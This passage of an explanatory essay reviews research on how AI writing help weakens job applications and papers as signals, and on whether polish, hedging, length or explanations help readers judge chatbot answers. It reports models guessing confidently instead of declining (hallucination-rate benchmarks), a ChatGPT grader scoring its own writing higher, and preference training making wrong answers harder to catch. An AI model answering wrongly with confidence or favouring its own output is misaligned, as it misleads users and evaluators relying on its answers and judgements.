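It's less clear how employers learned that tailored proposals no longer predicted good work. The average employer in these data posted fewer than two coding jobs in each period, too few to learn this from experience, as the employer in Spence's model does. Many had probably heard about ChatGPT, or noticed a dozen applicants restating the job post in the same way. They may also have been reading less closely. Tuck School of Business' *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?* quotes Galdin as saying that employers get around 60 applications within a few minutes. In the data, the average number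 per job rose from 29 to 63. Employers who skim will give less weight to what a proposal says, whether or not they distrust it.

One result fits the trap view better. Proposals written with the platform's tool did better than others with the same score, bid and reputation, even though employers couldn't see who had used it. The advantage was equivalent to cutting the bid by $23. Perhaps these proposals were more polished in ways the score barely reflects, and employers still liked that. But only paying members could use the tool, and they may have been more attractive to employers for other reasons.

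Galdin and Silbert also report that, before language models, the score had a correlation of 0.55 with workers' ability. This looks like a direct measure of how well writing revealed competence, but nobody tested the workers. The researchers inferred each worker's ability from how long that worker spent on the proposal. They assumed that an effort of e costs a worker of ability a

e² / (2 exp(a))

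so that the same effort costs an abler worker less, and then calculated how able each worker must have been for the observed effort to be worthwhile. Since more effort also produced higher scores, part of the 0.55 is built into the method. The inferred ability does mean something, though, because workers who had more of it were more likely to finish with five stars.

The study's best-known figures come from a simulation in which Galdin and Silbert took their model of the market before ChatGPT and made written proposals completely uninformative, leaving everything else unchanged. In the simulation, employers hire the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. This is partly because more able workers tend to have slightly higher costs, so they lose out when employers have little besides bids to go on. Employers end up no worse off overall, since they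 pay about 5% less for the less able workers they get.

The real market had not gone that far, because a better proposal was still worth $15. The simulation is also hard to check against what happened next. The share of jobs that workers completed fell by only about 1%, but language models may have improved weaker programmers' work as well as their proposals.

### Better letters, weaker evidence

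*Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) studied the launch of the same tool using 5.5 million applications from January to September 2023. It measured tailoring by the keywords a proposal shared with the job post, giving more weight to rare words and ignoring style. After the launch, the link between tailoring and callbacks (an employer starting a private chat with the applicant) weakened by 51%, and the link with job offers weakened by 79%, even though only about 17% of proposals in that period came from the tool.

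These percentages describe the effect of a fixed amount of keyword overlap. Overlap seems to have varied more after the launch, so the fall per standard deviation was probably smaller, as it was in Galdin and Silbert's data. The two studies cover the same website in overlapping months, so the second confirms the measurement but doesn't show that the same thing happened elsewhere.

Access to the tool nevertheless raised a worker's chance of a callback, from about 7.0% to 7.4%, and the implied gain for workers who actually used it was about 3.6 percentage points. This result is statistically weak, and it faded after two months, perhaps because employers got better at noticing machine-written proposals. But there's nothing contradictory about a tool that helps its users while making everybody's letters less informative. In Cui and colleagues' model, an employer who sees a letter of quality h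 estimates the worker's productivity as

k × (h − A × g(h))

where both quality and productivity are relative to the average, k is the weight that the employer gives to letters, A is the tool's boost to a letter, and g(h) is the chance that a letter that good had the tool's help. The employer marks every letter down a little, because any of them might have had help, and marks good letters down most.

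In the example the researchers use for their simulations, k is 0.5, the boost is 1, and half of all workers have the tool. Before the tool existed, a worker whose unaided letter was 1.5 better than average got an estimate of 0.75 from the employer. If this worker uses the tool, the letter rises to 2.5, the employer thinks there is a 73% chance that it had help, and the estimate is 0.88. If the worker doesn't use it, the employer still discounts the letter, though it had no help, and the estimate is 0.44. Workers therefore benefit from using the tool, and much of the harm falls on those who go without it.

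The tool helped weak writers more, which also makes letters less informative. Workers who were best at tailoring their letters gained about 27% less from access than those who were worst at it. Most users barely edited the tool's letters, and over three quarters of the letters were sent within a minute. When the same worker spent an extra three and a half minutes before sending one, the chance of an offer was 0.31 percentage points higher, about half the average of 0.6%. The editing may not have caused this, since people take more trouble over jobs that suit them.

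Cui and colleagues found no change in the share of jobs that employers filled or workers completed, and employers relied slightly more on applicants' past reviews when choosing whom to contact. The unchanged share of filled jobs is consistent with the simulation, which changes who gets hired but lowers the share of jobs filled only from about 41% to about 40%.

In *Labor Market Signals*, Abbas Nejad, Musillo and colleagues tested whether chatbots help applicants when recruiters read every letter with some care. In spring 2024, 137 students at Tilburg and Utrecht universities in the Netherlands wrote cover letters for real entry-level positions at Philips, PwC, Rabobank or VodafoneZiggo. The researchers gave some of the students ChatGPT 3.5 and blocked it for the rest. Two recruiters from the chosen firm then marked each letter without knowing that there were two groups.

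Recruiters rated the letters from the ChatGPT group 0.22 standard deviations higher, with the largest gains in the opening and closing paragraphs and among the weaker letters. But they were no more likely to say they would invite the writer to an interview. Abbas Nejad and colleagues' explanation is that recruiters cared most about the applicant's motivation and the letter's clarity, and saw no clear improvement in either. Students had asked ChatGPT for help with their motivation about as often as with anything else. ChatGPT removed more than a third of their language errors, but its longer words made the letters harder to read.

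That explanation is plausible, but an experiment with 137 students is too small to establish it. The estimated gain was 0.15 standard deviations for the motivation section and 0.28 for the closing, each with a margin of error of about 0.22, so the true gains could easily be equal. The result for interviews is just as imprecise, since the data are compatible with ChatGPT either more than halving or more than doubling the odds that an applicant had a good chance of an interview. The experiment does support the idea that a recruiter can think a letter is better written without thinking much better of the applicant.

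In a second experiment, Abbas Nejad and colleagues had 401 recruiters judge some of the same letters. Recruiters who knew which letters were written with ChatGPT's help didn't mark letters differently on average, but they rated the best unaided letters more highly and were more willing to interview their writers. Recruiters seem to value a strong letter more when they know a person wrote it, but they normally don't know, and those in this experiment could not tell by reading.

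The Dutch study also raises a doubt about the evidence from Freelancer.com. When the researchers had ChatGPT grade the letters, it consistently gave higher scores to those it had helped write, even though it wasn't told which they were. If Galdin and Silbert's grader, a different language model, has a similar bias, it scored AI-written proposals too highly. Employers would then seem to ignore tailoring when they actually disagreed with the grader about which proposals were well tailored. This bias probably doesn't fully explain the result, since Cui and colleagues counted keywords instead of using a language model and also found a large fall in employers' response to tailoring.

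### When writing help makes people easier to judge

*Algorithmic Writing Assistance on Jobseekers' Resumes Increases Hires* describes an experiment from 2021, before ChatGPT, in which Wiles, Munyikwa and Horton gave a random selection of new job-seekers on an online platform a tool that suggested corrections to their spelling, grammar and phrasing. Employers hired these people 8% more often than the others and were no less satisfied with their work. If clumsy English had been a sign of poor work, hiding it should have left employers less satisfied. The researchers concluded that better writing in this market makes a person's qualifications easier to see but isn't itself a signal of ability.

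The two accounts conflict less than they appear to. A grammar checker corrects what the applicant has written, while a chatbot can also supply the content, including signs that the applicant has read the job post. On Freelancer.com, employers paid a lot for those signs and very little for the reusable qualities, so a tool that corrected only grammar would have destroyed little information there. Most people in the résumé experiment also came from non-English-speaking countries. As Abbas Nejad and colleagues note, about 8% of the words in a typical unaided résumé contained an error, compared with about 3% in the Dutch students' letters. Many good workers were probably losing jobs over mistakes that had nothing to do with the work, which is the output view's objection to judging people by their polish.

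Employer satisfaction isn't a very sensitive test for lost information, though. Suppose the tool leads employers to hire 108 people instead of 100. The extra 8 are about 7% of the total, so even if each of them were 20 percentage points less likely to satisfy the employer, average satisfaction would fall by only about 1.5 points, which could easily go unnoticed.

In *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, Cowgill, Hernández-Lagos and Wright (2026) measured the loss of information more directly. In 2023 they recruited 343 people to write pitches, either for jobs in data science and management consulting or for new businesses in retail and education. Each person had experience in only one of the two fields but wrote a pitch for both, first alone and then with the option of using ChatGPT to improve it. The researchers, who knew each writer's background, then had 801 people with experience of hiring or investing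 read the pitches and estimate the probability that the writer had worked in the field.

When writers could use ChatGPT, their pitches were better and more alike, and evaluators' errors rose by 4% to 9%. Evaluators also became more willing to pay for other evidence, such as a background check. The loss looks modest beside the earlier worked example, in which polish became almost useless, though the two measures aren't directly comparable. Still, the experiment suggests either that evaluators had never learned much about the writers from these pitches, or that they could still learn something from the content after ChatGPT had smoothed the prose.

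The measured loss may be smaller than it would be in practice, because evaluators knew which pitches came from ChatGPT users and could allow for it, which an employer usually can't do. But the ChatGPT version was always a second draft, so some of the loss may have come from redrafting alone.

More surprisingly, evaluators became more accurate when the writers came from countries where English isn't the main language. Cowgill and colleagues explain this with a model in which the quality of a pitch is

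s = a + e + b + noise

where a is effort, e is expertise and b is the boost from the chatbot, which is zero when nobody has one. (I have simplified their notation.) What matters is whether experts get a bigger boost than other people, which the model captures by the covariance of e and b.

Suppose expertise and noise each have a variance of 1, and the boost from a chatbot has a variance of 2. Without chatbots, the quality of a pitch accounts for half of the variation in expertise. If the boost is unrelated to expertise, it acts as extra noise, and the figure drops to a quarter. But if experts gain much more than others, so that the covariance between expertise and the boost is 1, the figure rises to two thirds. Across all the writers in the experiment, the covariance was slightly negative, so ChatGPT helped non-experts a little more, but among writers from non-English-speaking countries it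 helped experts more.

For example, a chatbot could help the bridge engineer who writes in a third language put corrosion measurements into clear English, while someone who knows neither English nor bridges may not know what to ask for or notice when the answer is wrong. The experiment used the 2023 version of ChatGPT, and better chatbots could erode the engineer's advantage by requiring less of the user.

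### Research papers

In science, the best-known evidence comes from *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, which Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues published in Science in December 2025. They collected 2.1 million preprints (papers posted online before peer review) from three large archives between January 2018 and June 2024. To find papers written with a language model's help, they had GPT-3.5 rewrite abstracts from before 2023, compared the wording with the originals, and looked for the same differences in later abstracts.

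Researchers who started using language models then posted 36% to 60% more papers than similar researchers who didn't, depending on the archive. The increase was largest among researchers with Asian names, reaching 89% in one archive for those at Asian institutions, which fits the idea that language models most help people who find it hard to write in English. Reviewers and editors therefore have more papers to read and more reason to look for a quick way to judge them.

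Kusumegi and colleagues found that papers with more complex writing were more likely to reach a peer-reviewed journal or conference if they showed no sign of machine help, but less likely to if they were machine-assisted. They found the same pattern in reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to ICLR 2024, a leading machine learning conference. They conclude that complex machine-written language often disguises weak science.

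Complexity isn't polish, however. The study measures it by reversing the Flesch Reading Ease score, whose standard formula is

206.8 − 1.015 × (words per sentence) − 84.6 × (syllables per word)

Lengthening the average sentence from 20 words to 30 raises a text's complexity score by about 10 points, whether the extra words are careful qualifications or padding. A good editor often lowers a paper's score. Oppenheimer's readers thought less of writers who used needlessly long words. When the Dutch students used ChatGPT, their letters became more correct but harder to read. The link between complexity and publication among unaided papers may simply reflect that some research requires technical language.

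A simpler possible explanation for the reversal is that complexity among machine-assisted papers mostly reflects how much of the writing the author handed over. Suppose one researcher has a chatbot fix a few sentences in a solid paper, and another has it write up thin results from start to finish. The second paper will be worse, and probably more complex, because language models write that way. The detection method makes this explanation more likely, since it uses only abstracts and tends to miss papers whose authors heavily edited the machine's text. It therefore counts those papers as unaided, perhaps including some of the best machine-assisted work.

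Publication is also a rough measure of quality. The researchers counted only papers published by June 2024, so a preprint posted in May 2024 had about a month to get through peer review. They adjusted for field and month of posting, and the ICLR scores avoid the problem of delay. But the scores and publication decisions came from people who had read the text. If reviewers recognised a machine's style in 2023 and marked it down, the most obviously machine-written papers would have done worse even if the research was just as good.

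This makes it hard to say whether reviewers were being fooled. On Freelancer.com, researchers could compare employers' choices with how the work turned out. Here the reviewers' verdicts are both the judgements being tested and the measure of quality. If the verdicts are a fair guide to quality, reviewers were already rejecting the weak papers behind the complex prose, as the vigilance view would predict. If they aren't, the study doesn't show that those papers were weak. Kusumegi and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't shown cause and effect.

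A reader who knows which papers had machine help can still use a reversed cue. For a reader who doesn't know, complexity is a good sign in one group of papers and a bad sign in the other, so the two partly cancel out. How much they cancel depends on the proportion of papers written with machine help. The data end in June 2024, before the arrival of models that reason at length before answering, and that proportion has probably changed since then.

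## What polish says about the correctness of a chatbot's answer

Employers on Freelancer.com and reviewers of research papers use a text to judge its author, but someone who asks a chatbot a question mostly wants to know whether the answer is right. If one chatbot writes better than another, it may well be right more often too, because a stronger model tends to do both better. But polish is almost no help in telling which of a single chatbot's answers are right, since nearly everything it writes is equally polished.

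### Comparing chatbots and comparing answers

Polish can help readers pick out right answers in a mix from different chatbots, even if it doesn't help them judge answers from the same one. Suppose an older chatbot writes clumsily and gets 50 of 100 questions right, while a newer one writes polished prose and gets 90 of 100 right. Together, 64% of their right answers are polished (90 of 140), but only 17% of their wrong ones are (10 of 60). A reader who is given one right and one wrong answer at random and picks the more polished one, guessing when they are equally polished, will be correct 74% of the time. But if both answers come from the newer chatbot, they are equally polished, and the reader has a 50% chance of picking the right one.

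In the combined pile, polish is nearly four times as common among right answers as among wrong ones. Readers could have learned almost the same rule from the human writers in the earlier example, where polish multiplied the odds of competence by four. The rule can therefore help readers choose a chatbot but still be a bad way to decide which of its answers to believe.

Even across chatbots, polish and correctness are only loosely linked. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, complains that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wanted. He quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who concedes that the company has more work to do to make its new models "nice to work with".

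Some tests of chatbots also combine polish and correctness in a single score. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the firm's AA-Briefcase test gives models realistic business projects and scores their work separately on presentation, quality of analysis, and whether it meets a list of requirements. The firm then merges these scores into one headline rating, so a model can move up the ranking through better presentation alone.

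### What better chatbots do for a reader who trusts polish

Suppose all of a chatbot's answers are polished, and a reader who knows the chatbot's overall accuracy still multiplies the odds that an answer is right by four because it reads well. If 40% of the answers are right, the reader turns odds of 2 to 3 into 8 to 3 and is 73% confident. If 90% are right, the reader turns odds of 9 to 1 into 36 to 1 and is 97% confident.

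| Answers that are right | Reader's confidence | Overestimate | Errors per 100 answers | Errors the reader expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 73% | 33 points | 60 | 27 |
| 60% | 86% | 26 points | 40 | 14 |
| 80% | 94% | 14 points | 20 | 6 |
| 90% | 97% | 7 points | 10 | 3 |
| 98% | 99.5% | 1.5 points | 2 | 0.5 |

Better chatbots thus remove most of the calibration error even if the reader learns nothing, but they don't improve discrimination. In every row, a reader who goes by polish picks the right answer from a pair half the time.

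The remaining calibration error can be expensive. At 90% accuracy, the reader is only 7 percentage points too confident, but expects about 3 errors in 100 answers when there are 10. Suppose an undetected error costs £500 and a reliable check costs £20. Errors then cost an average of £50 per answer, so every answer is worth checking, but the reader thinks they cost about £14 and doesn't check them.

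### Wrong answers in place of "I don't know"

A chatbot can make its answers more trustworthy by declining the questions it would get wrong. This also gives readers a sign they can see, which polish no longer does. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* measures how often models do this, using 3,000 factual questions on subjects such as law, health and software engineering. Another language model grades each response as correct, incorrect, partial or not attempted. The firm then calculates what it calls the hallucination rate:

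incorrect / (incorrect + partial + not attempted)

This formula leaves out correct answers. A rate of 50% means that, of the questions a model failed to answer correctly, it answered half wrongly and gave a partial answer or none to the other half. It doesn't mean that half of all the model's answers are wrong. A model that gets 900 questions right, 50 wrong and declines 50 has the same rate as one that gets 100 right, 450 wrong and declines 450.

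Leading models differ widely on this measure. In the October 2026 results, the rate was 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for its Gemini 4 Carbon. Even a model that knows a lot can guess most of the time when it doesn't know the answer. In November, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra had a rate of 59%, although only Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 answered a larger share of questions correctly.

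The firm also publishes a net score, which is the percentage of questions a model gets right minus the percentage it gets wrong. Readers can use the two figures to estimate roughly how far to trust a model's answers. Gemini 4 Carbon's net score of 54 and hallucination rate of 11% imply that it gets about 59% of the questions right and 5% wrong. Leaving partial answers aside, it is right about 93% of the time when it answers. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 has a net score of 48 and gets about 66% right, so it gets about 18% wrong and is right only about 79% of the time when it answers. Its hallucination rate works out at about half.

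Opus 5.5 gives more correct answers, but a reader who can't check them may be better off with Carbon. The reader who multiplies the odds by four would be about 5 points too confident in Carbon's answers and about 15 points too confident in Opus 5.5's.

A low rate doesn't prove that a model knows much, because a model could get a rate of zero by declining every question. In an earlier Artificial Analysis ranking, a tiny model, MiniCPM5-1B, had the lowest rate, 1%.

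Models have become much better at this. When the firm launched the test in November 2025, all but three models were more likely to give a wrong answer than a right one (Artificial Analysis, 2025). In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that OpenAI had cut the rate from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra without losing accuracy. Those figures come from the first version of the test. The firm has since dropped questions that had become too easy and added new ones, so GPT-6.2 Astra's 59% doesn't show that OpenAI's models have got worse. The harder questions also make these figures a poor guide to how often a chatbot is wrong in everyday use.

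Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics* that OpenAI revised its own published hallucination figure for GPT-6 Astra from 4.2% to 2% after the launch. This doesn't contradict the 51%, because the two figures measure different things, and readers need to know what a hallucination rate is a percentage of before they can interpret it.

### Hedging, length and repetition

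Most chatbot answers are neither refusals nor completely certain. How confident they sound can help a reader judge whether they are correct only if the wrong answers sound less confident than the right ones. Good calibration isn't enough, since a model that is right 80% of the time would be perfectly calibrated if every answer came with a stated confidence of 80%.

Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026), in *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, had two models answer factual questions and then state the probability that each answer was right. They compared these probabilities with alternatives, including adjusted versions and a constant used for every answer. They used the Brier score, the average squared gap between the confidence in an answer and the truth (1 if the answer is right, 0 if it's wrong), so lower is better. On 144 answers to new questions, the four options scored between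 0.116 and 0.135. One of the four was the constant, so the models' stated confidence doesn't seem to have added much.

But results like this depend heavily on how answers are graded. Many studies accept an answer only if it matches a list of approved wordings. In a first set of 141 answers, this method rejected 48 of the 115 that human judges considered correct. For example, a model might give a correct answer a confidence of 1.00, which an adjustment lowers to 0.72. If the grader wrongly rejects the answer, the squared-error penalty is 1.00 for the model's figure and 0.52 for the adjusted one, so the adjusted figure looks better. With the right grade, the penalties are 0 and 0.08, so the model's own figure is better.

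These errors all favour lower confidence, and together they can lead to a bad decision. A user who chose a confidence measure using the faulty grades, and then accepted only answers rated at 80% or more, would have rejected 57 correct answers in every 100 to avoid 8 wrong ones. The difference was much smaller on the new questions. Incomplete reference answers could inflate a hallucination rate in the same way, although Artificial Analysis says it has corrected ambiguous and faulty questions in its test.

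Hedging may not help readers even when it's accurate. In *Justified or Just Convincing?*, Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) reworded models' explanations so that the confidence they expressed matched how likely the answer was to be correct, but this didn't reliably help raters tell right answers from wrong ones. The reason isn't clear. Perhaps the levels of confidence varied too little to be useful, or the raters paid more attention to the argument than to the hedges.

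Length is even harder to interpret. A long answer may contain more evidence, or just more claims that could be wrong. If a model writes more when a question is difficult, its longer answers could be wrong more often, even though they look more thorough. A user can also change the length without changing the content, by asking for the same answer in half as many words. To learn much from length, a reader would have to know how it relates to accuracy for a particular model and kind of question.

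Asking the same question several times is more promising. Suppose a chatbot answers 60% of questions correctly every time, and on the other 40% picks at random from ten equally plausible wrong answers. Two attempts will agree on all of the first group and a tenth of the second, which is 64% of questions. If they agree, the answer is right 94% of the time (60 out of 64), and if they disagree, both are wrong.

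This works only if the chatbot makes different mistakes each time. If it always gives the same wrong answer to each question it gets wrong, the attempts will always agree and the reader will learn nothing from comparing them. The consultant in the bridge example could ask about the load limit five times and get 18 tonnes every time.

For math problems, Zhu and colleagues' method compares an explanation with the model's other attempts at the same problem, then rewrites it to highlight the inconsistencies. This helped raters. For factual questions, they used information from outside fact-checking instead. This also helped, but a reader with a fact-check hardly needs the chatbot's explanation.

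### Whether an explanation exposes the error

A reader who can't tell from an answer's tone whether it's right may be able to tell from its reasons. If the engineer's memo shows how the corrosion measurements lead to 12 tonnes, another engineer can find a mistake in the calculation. Zhu and colleagues use the term "error verifiability" for how well an explanation lets someone judge whether the answer is correct.

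To measure it, they first have a rater judge the answer alone, and then have a rater judge it with the explanation. This gives four groups: right answers that the rater accepted or rejected without the explanation, and wrong answers that the rater accepted or rejected. The score is the average

¼ × (R₁ + R₂ + W₁ + W₂)

where R₁ and R₂ are the shares of right answers that raters judge correctly once they have the explanation, among those first accepted and first rejected, and W₁ and W₂ are the same for wrong answers. The equal weights matter. A rater who believes everything said by a model that is 90% accurate will be right 90% of the time without catching a single error. On this measure the same rater gets 0.5, no better than chance.

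Three small language models did most of the rating. To check whether the models judged somewhat like people, the researchers also had 19 undergraduates judge answers to competition mathematics problems. The students were right 84% of the time when they saw only the answer and 81% when they also saw the reasoning. With about 150 judgements of each kind, the drop could easily be chance, but there's no sign that the explanations helped. These students had passed a mathematics test and could often check the answer themselves. People who know less might gain more from an explanation, or be more easily misled by one.

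Zhu and colleagues then followed two open models through their training. One of them, Tulu 3.1, gained 56 percentage points in accuracy on school mathematics problems between the raw model and the finished one, but its verifiability hardly changed. Preference training seems to have made errors harder to catch. Before it, raters who read the explanation caught 72% of the wrong answers that had looked right without it, but afterwards they caught only 60%.

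The researchers suggest that preference training made all the explanations more fluent and so removed clues to the wrong ones, as the trap view predicts. But training also changes which questions a model gets wrong. If it removes the blatant mistakes, the rest will be harder to catch however they are written. The fluency explanation is also slightly at odds with another of the paper's results, that changing the style of an explanation without adding information didn't help raters.

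The same doubt applies to the comparison of seven models, in which the most accurate tended to have the least verifiable explanations. Those models presumably failed on harder questions, and the raters were often weaker than the models they were judging. But ordinary users are in much the same position as those raters. A user who moves to a better chatbot will see fewer errors but may find each one harder to spot, whether because the prose is better or because the mistakes are subtler. None of the seven is a leading model now, so the size of the effect may have changed.

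### Polished prose that is hard to read

ChatGPT made the Dutch students' letters more correct but harder to read, and newer models' prose may also be hard to read. Clark, Martin and Mahowald (2026), in *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?*, searched machine text for constructions that earlier experiments had linked to slower or more difficult reading. These constructions include stacks of nouns ("bridge load limit review"), nouns used as verbs ("calendar it"), verbs for living things applied to objects or ideas, unusual word combinations, and long gaps between words that belong together.

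The researchers collected conversations, coding sessions and essays from 14 models and compared them with film subtitles, posts on a technical help site and student essays. All nine of the more advanced models used more unusual word combinations than people did, and more verbs that don't normally go with lifeless subjects. Most also stacked more nouns together in conversation. The researchers then translated each sentence into Japanese and back to get a plainer version with roughly the same meaning. The advanced models' original sentences generally had more of these difficult constructions than the paraphrases did. Translation tends to flatten any text, but that can't fully explain the difference, because the older Llama models' sentences changed much less.

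Clark and colleagues think the cause may lie in training on mathematics and code, where a model is rewarded for correct results and nobody has to understand the wording. If long outputs are also penalized, training favors compressed writing. To test this, they trained a small model to turn structured data into sentences, with a penalty for length. It soon chose the shorter of two equivalent wordings almost every time, for instance by leaving out an optional "that", and did the same in similar phrases that weren't in its training. It rarely did so in unrelated constructions. The experiment shows that such a mechanism is possible, but it doesn't establish that this is why Claude or GPT models write as they do.

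Developers can also reverse the trend toward denser prose. Claude Opus 5.5 scored lower than its predecessor, Opus 5, on 19 of 21 comparisons of features that make prose difficult to read. It is also among the most accurate models on AA-Omniscience, so more accurate models don't have to write more densely.

Clark and colleagues counted features of the text and didn't test how well anyone understood it. Cekini, Biondi and colleagues (2026) came a little closer to testing that in *The Cognitive Cost of LLM Writing*. They trained a model on eye-movement recordings to predict how long readers spend on each word, then applied it to 496 news articles and GPT-5.6 Terra's rewrites of them. The predicted time per word was about 1.6% higher for the rewrites, which used longer and rarer words. But the rewrites were slightly shorter, so the predicted time for a whole article was about 1.2% lower.

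The rewrites differed from the originals by less than 4 milliseconds per word, while the prediction model's typical error for a single text was about 15. Averaging over hundreds of articles can still reveal a difference that small, provided the model doesn't make a consistent mistake on machine text, which wasn't in its training data.

Research abstracts have also been getting harder to read, as measured by a standard formula that expresses reading difficulty as a school grade. *Accelerated Drift of Scientific Prose in the LLM Era* (2026) reports that the grade has been rising faster since 2022 in four collections of abstracts. The extra rise is about half a grade per year in AI and quantitative biology, and less in statistics and medicine. Most of it comes from longer words. The timing suggests that language models are involved. Like the Flesch score, however, the formula doesn't distinguish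 necessary technical terms from padding.

These results weaken the argument from processing fluency, which holds that polish fools readers because polished text is easy to take in. If a chatbot's prose has perfect grammar and neat headings but takes more effort per word, ease of reading can't be what makes it convincing, and the extra effort might even make it slightly less so. Even when the text is harder to read, readers could still take the headings and confident tone as signs of expertise, or assume that a detailed answer must have taken some work.

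Difficult prose also makes errors harder to find. A councillor who has to read a sentence about corrosion allowances three times may give up trying to follow the reasoning and accept the number.

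## Whether raters still reward polish in machine answers

If polish is a poor guide to which of a chatbot's answers are right, readers should give it little weight, but it is hard to find out whether they do. People who prefer the better-written of two answers may be responding to the writing, but that answer may also be more accurate or easier to follow. In *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026), readers on average preferred scientific passages that a language model had rewritten to the human originals, most of all for clarity. That preference is reasonable, because clarity is worth having. To test whether readers reward polish for its own sake, a researcher has to change the presentation while keeping correctness the same, or at least know which answers are correct.

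### The same answer in more words

The best-known experiments of this kind are in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024), which Nature Machine Intelligence published in January 2025. The researchers showed 301 people in the United States 40 questions each, with a chatbot's answers and explanations, and asked them to estimate the probability that each answer was right. Some people saw multiple-choice questions, ranging from high-school to professional level, and others saw trivia questions. Most participants knew little about the multiple-choice subjects, and the researchers told those judging trivia not to look anything up.

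In the first set of experiments, 122 participants saw the explanations that the models wrote by default. The researchers compared the participants' estimates with the model's own confidence, the probability it internally assigns to its answer, which chatbots don't normally show. The table gives the calibration error, which is the average gap in percentage points between confidence and accuracy, and discrimination, which is how often a right answer got a higher estimate than a wrong one (50% is chance).

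| | Model's own confidence | Readers, default explanation | Readers, wording matched to the model's confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration error, GPT-3.5 | 10.4 | 26.4 | 15.0 |
| Calibration error, PaLM 2 | 15.4 | 29.1 | 22.5 |
| Calibration error, GPT-4o mini | 14.1 | 16.5 | 11.1 |
| Discrimination, GPT-3.5 | 75% | 59% | 69% |
| Discrimination, PaLM 2 | 75% | 60% | 65% |
| Discrimination, GPT-4o mini | 78% | 59% | 69% |

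Readers of the default explanations overestimated how often the models were right, which may be partly due to the choice of questions. The researchers wanted the model's confidence to range evenly from low to high, so they included many hard questions. GPT-4o mini answered 85% of a larger sample of trivia questions correctly but only 63% of those in the experiment. Someone who knew the model's usual record and estimated 85% every time would have been off by 22 points, more than the participants' 16.5. But PaLM 2 got about half the questions right in both the full set and the experiment, and readers' calibration error was largest for that model. The choice of questions also doesn't explain why readers could barely tell right answers from wrong ones.

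In the second set, 179 other people saw explanations that the models had been instructed to write. The versions for each answer differed in stated confidence (sure, somewhat sure or not sure) and in detail (long, short or with no reasons). GPT-3.5's long versions had a median of 115 words and its short ones 34. Each participant saw only one version of each question, so the comparison is between people who saw different versions of the same answer.

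Longer explanations made people more confident. The data were 25 times more likely if long explanations raise confidence above short ones than if length makes no difference. A long explanation also contains more argument, so readers may have been responding to the reasons rather than the length. If so, the reasons didn't improve their discrimination, which was 54% with the long explanations and 57% when people saw only a sentence such as "I am not sure that the answer is [A]".

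Tone also had a strong effect, but the change wasn't only in tone. In one question, two carts collide and stick together, and the right answer was that they then have the same velocity. When told to doubt this answer, GPT-3.5 wrote that the carts might be moving in different directions, which is impossible if they are stuck together. A reader who trusted that version less could have been reacting to the physics error.

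An earlier experiment had a similar result. In *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard* (2024), Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo had language models write answers in more and less assertive styles. The more assertive style led annotators to think the answers contained fewer factual errors.

The last column of the table is a simulation. Steyvers and colleagues took the second set of estimates and kept only those where the tone of the explanation happened to match the model's confidence, so no participant used a chatbot whose wording followed its confidence. They also chose the cut-off points between low, medium and high confidence that worked best on the same data, which inflates the result. Averaged over all the cut-offs they tried, discrimination for GPT-3.5 was 65% instead of 69%, and the calibration error was about 20 points instead of 15, which is still better than with the default explanations.

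Zhu and colleagues, by contrast, found that matching an answer's wording to its chance of being right did not reliably help raters. Steyvers and colleagues' explanations may have worked better because they opened with a blunt statement of doubt or certainty, and because the questions were chosen so that each was warranted about equally often.

Knowing which answers were doubtful didn't help people answer the questions themselves. In the multiple-choice experiments, participants also gave their own answers, and they agreed with the model 82% of the time. When they disagreed with it, they were right 33% of the time and the model was right 39% of the time. Matched wording didn't change this, because participants had no better answer than the model's. If the consultant's memo had described the 18 tonnes as somewhat uncertain, the councillors would have known to distrust the figure, but not what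 the right one was.

All three models are old. Current chatbots would get many more of these questions right, so readers' overestimates would shrink, but readers would be no better at picking out the wrong answers.

Readers do notice some defects, such as an inconsistent explanation, but a wrong answer can come with a coherent one. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions* (2025), people rated the justifications of an AI assistant called Theta about equally highly whether its answer was right or wrong. But they became less confident in their own answers when Theta's explanation was inconsistent.

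### Votes by ordinary users and by researchers

Public voting sites have far more raters than any experiment. On the site behind *Search Arena* (2025), people put a question to two chatbots that can search the web and vote for the answer they prefer. The study covers more than 12,000 votes. To separate the presentation of an answer from the general quality of the model that wrote it, the researchers fitted a formula that in simplified form is

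log odds that A wins = (strength of A's model − strength of B's model) + γ × (difference in some feature)

where γ measures how much voters reward the feature. For length, γ was 0.334. If two models are equally strong and one answer is longer by one unit on the study's normalised scale, the longer answer wins 58% of the time.

*SciArena* (2025) used the same approach for questions about scientific literature. 102 researchers, each with at least two peer-reviewed publications and an hour's training, cast 20,832 votes. The table converts both studies' results into the chance that an answer with one more unit of a feature beats an otherwise equal one.

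| Feature | Search Arena, general users | SciArena, researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 58% | 54% |
| Number of references | 55% | 51% |
| References that support the claim | 57% | 54% |
| Irrelevant references | 57% | 46% (includes contradicting ones) |

General users rewarded irrelevant references almost as much as relevant ones, while researchers marked answers down for irrelevant ones. Voters who don't open the references can judge them only by their number. *OmniScientist* (2025) reports a similar pattern on another site for scientific questions, where answers that cited a few well-chosen works often lost to answers that cited many.

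Length and the number of references are surface features that are easy to produce and that readers can take for thoroughness, though they are not polish in the strict sense. SciArena removed bold type and bullet points from the answers before anyone voted, so its results can't show whether formatting affects votes.

These votes are also weaker evidence than an experiment, because a longer answer may be better. The formula adjusts for each model's average strength, but a model's longer answers may still be its more useful ones. Search Arena's users favored length less when they wanted to look up a fact (γ = 0.156, about half the overall figure), as one would expect if people want detail when the question calls for it.

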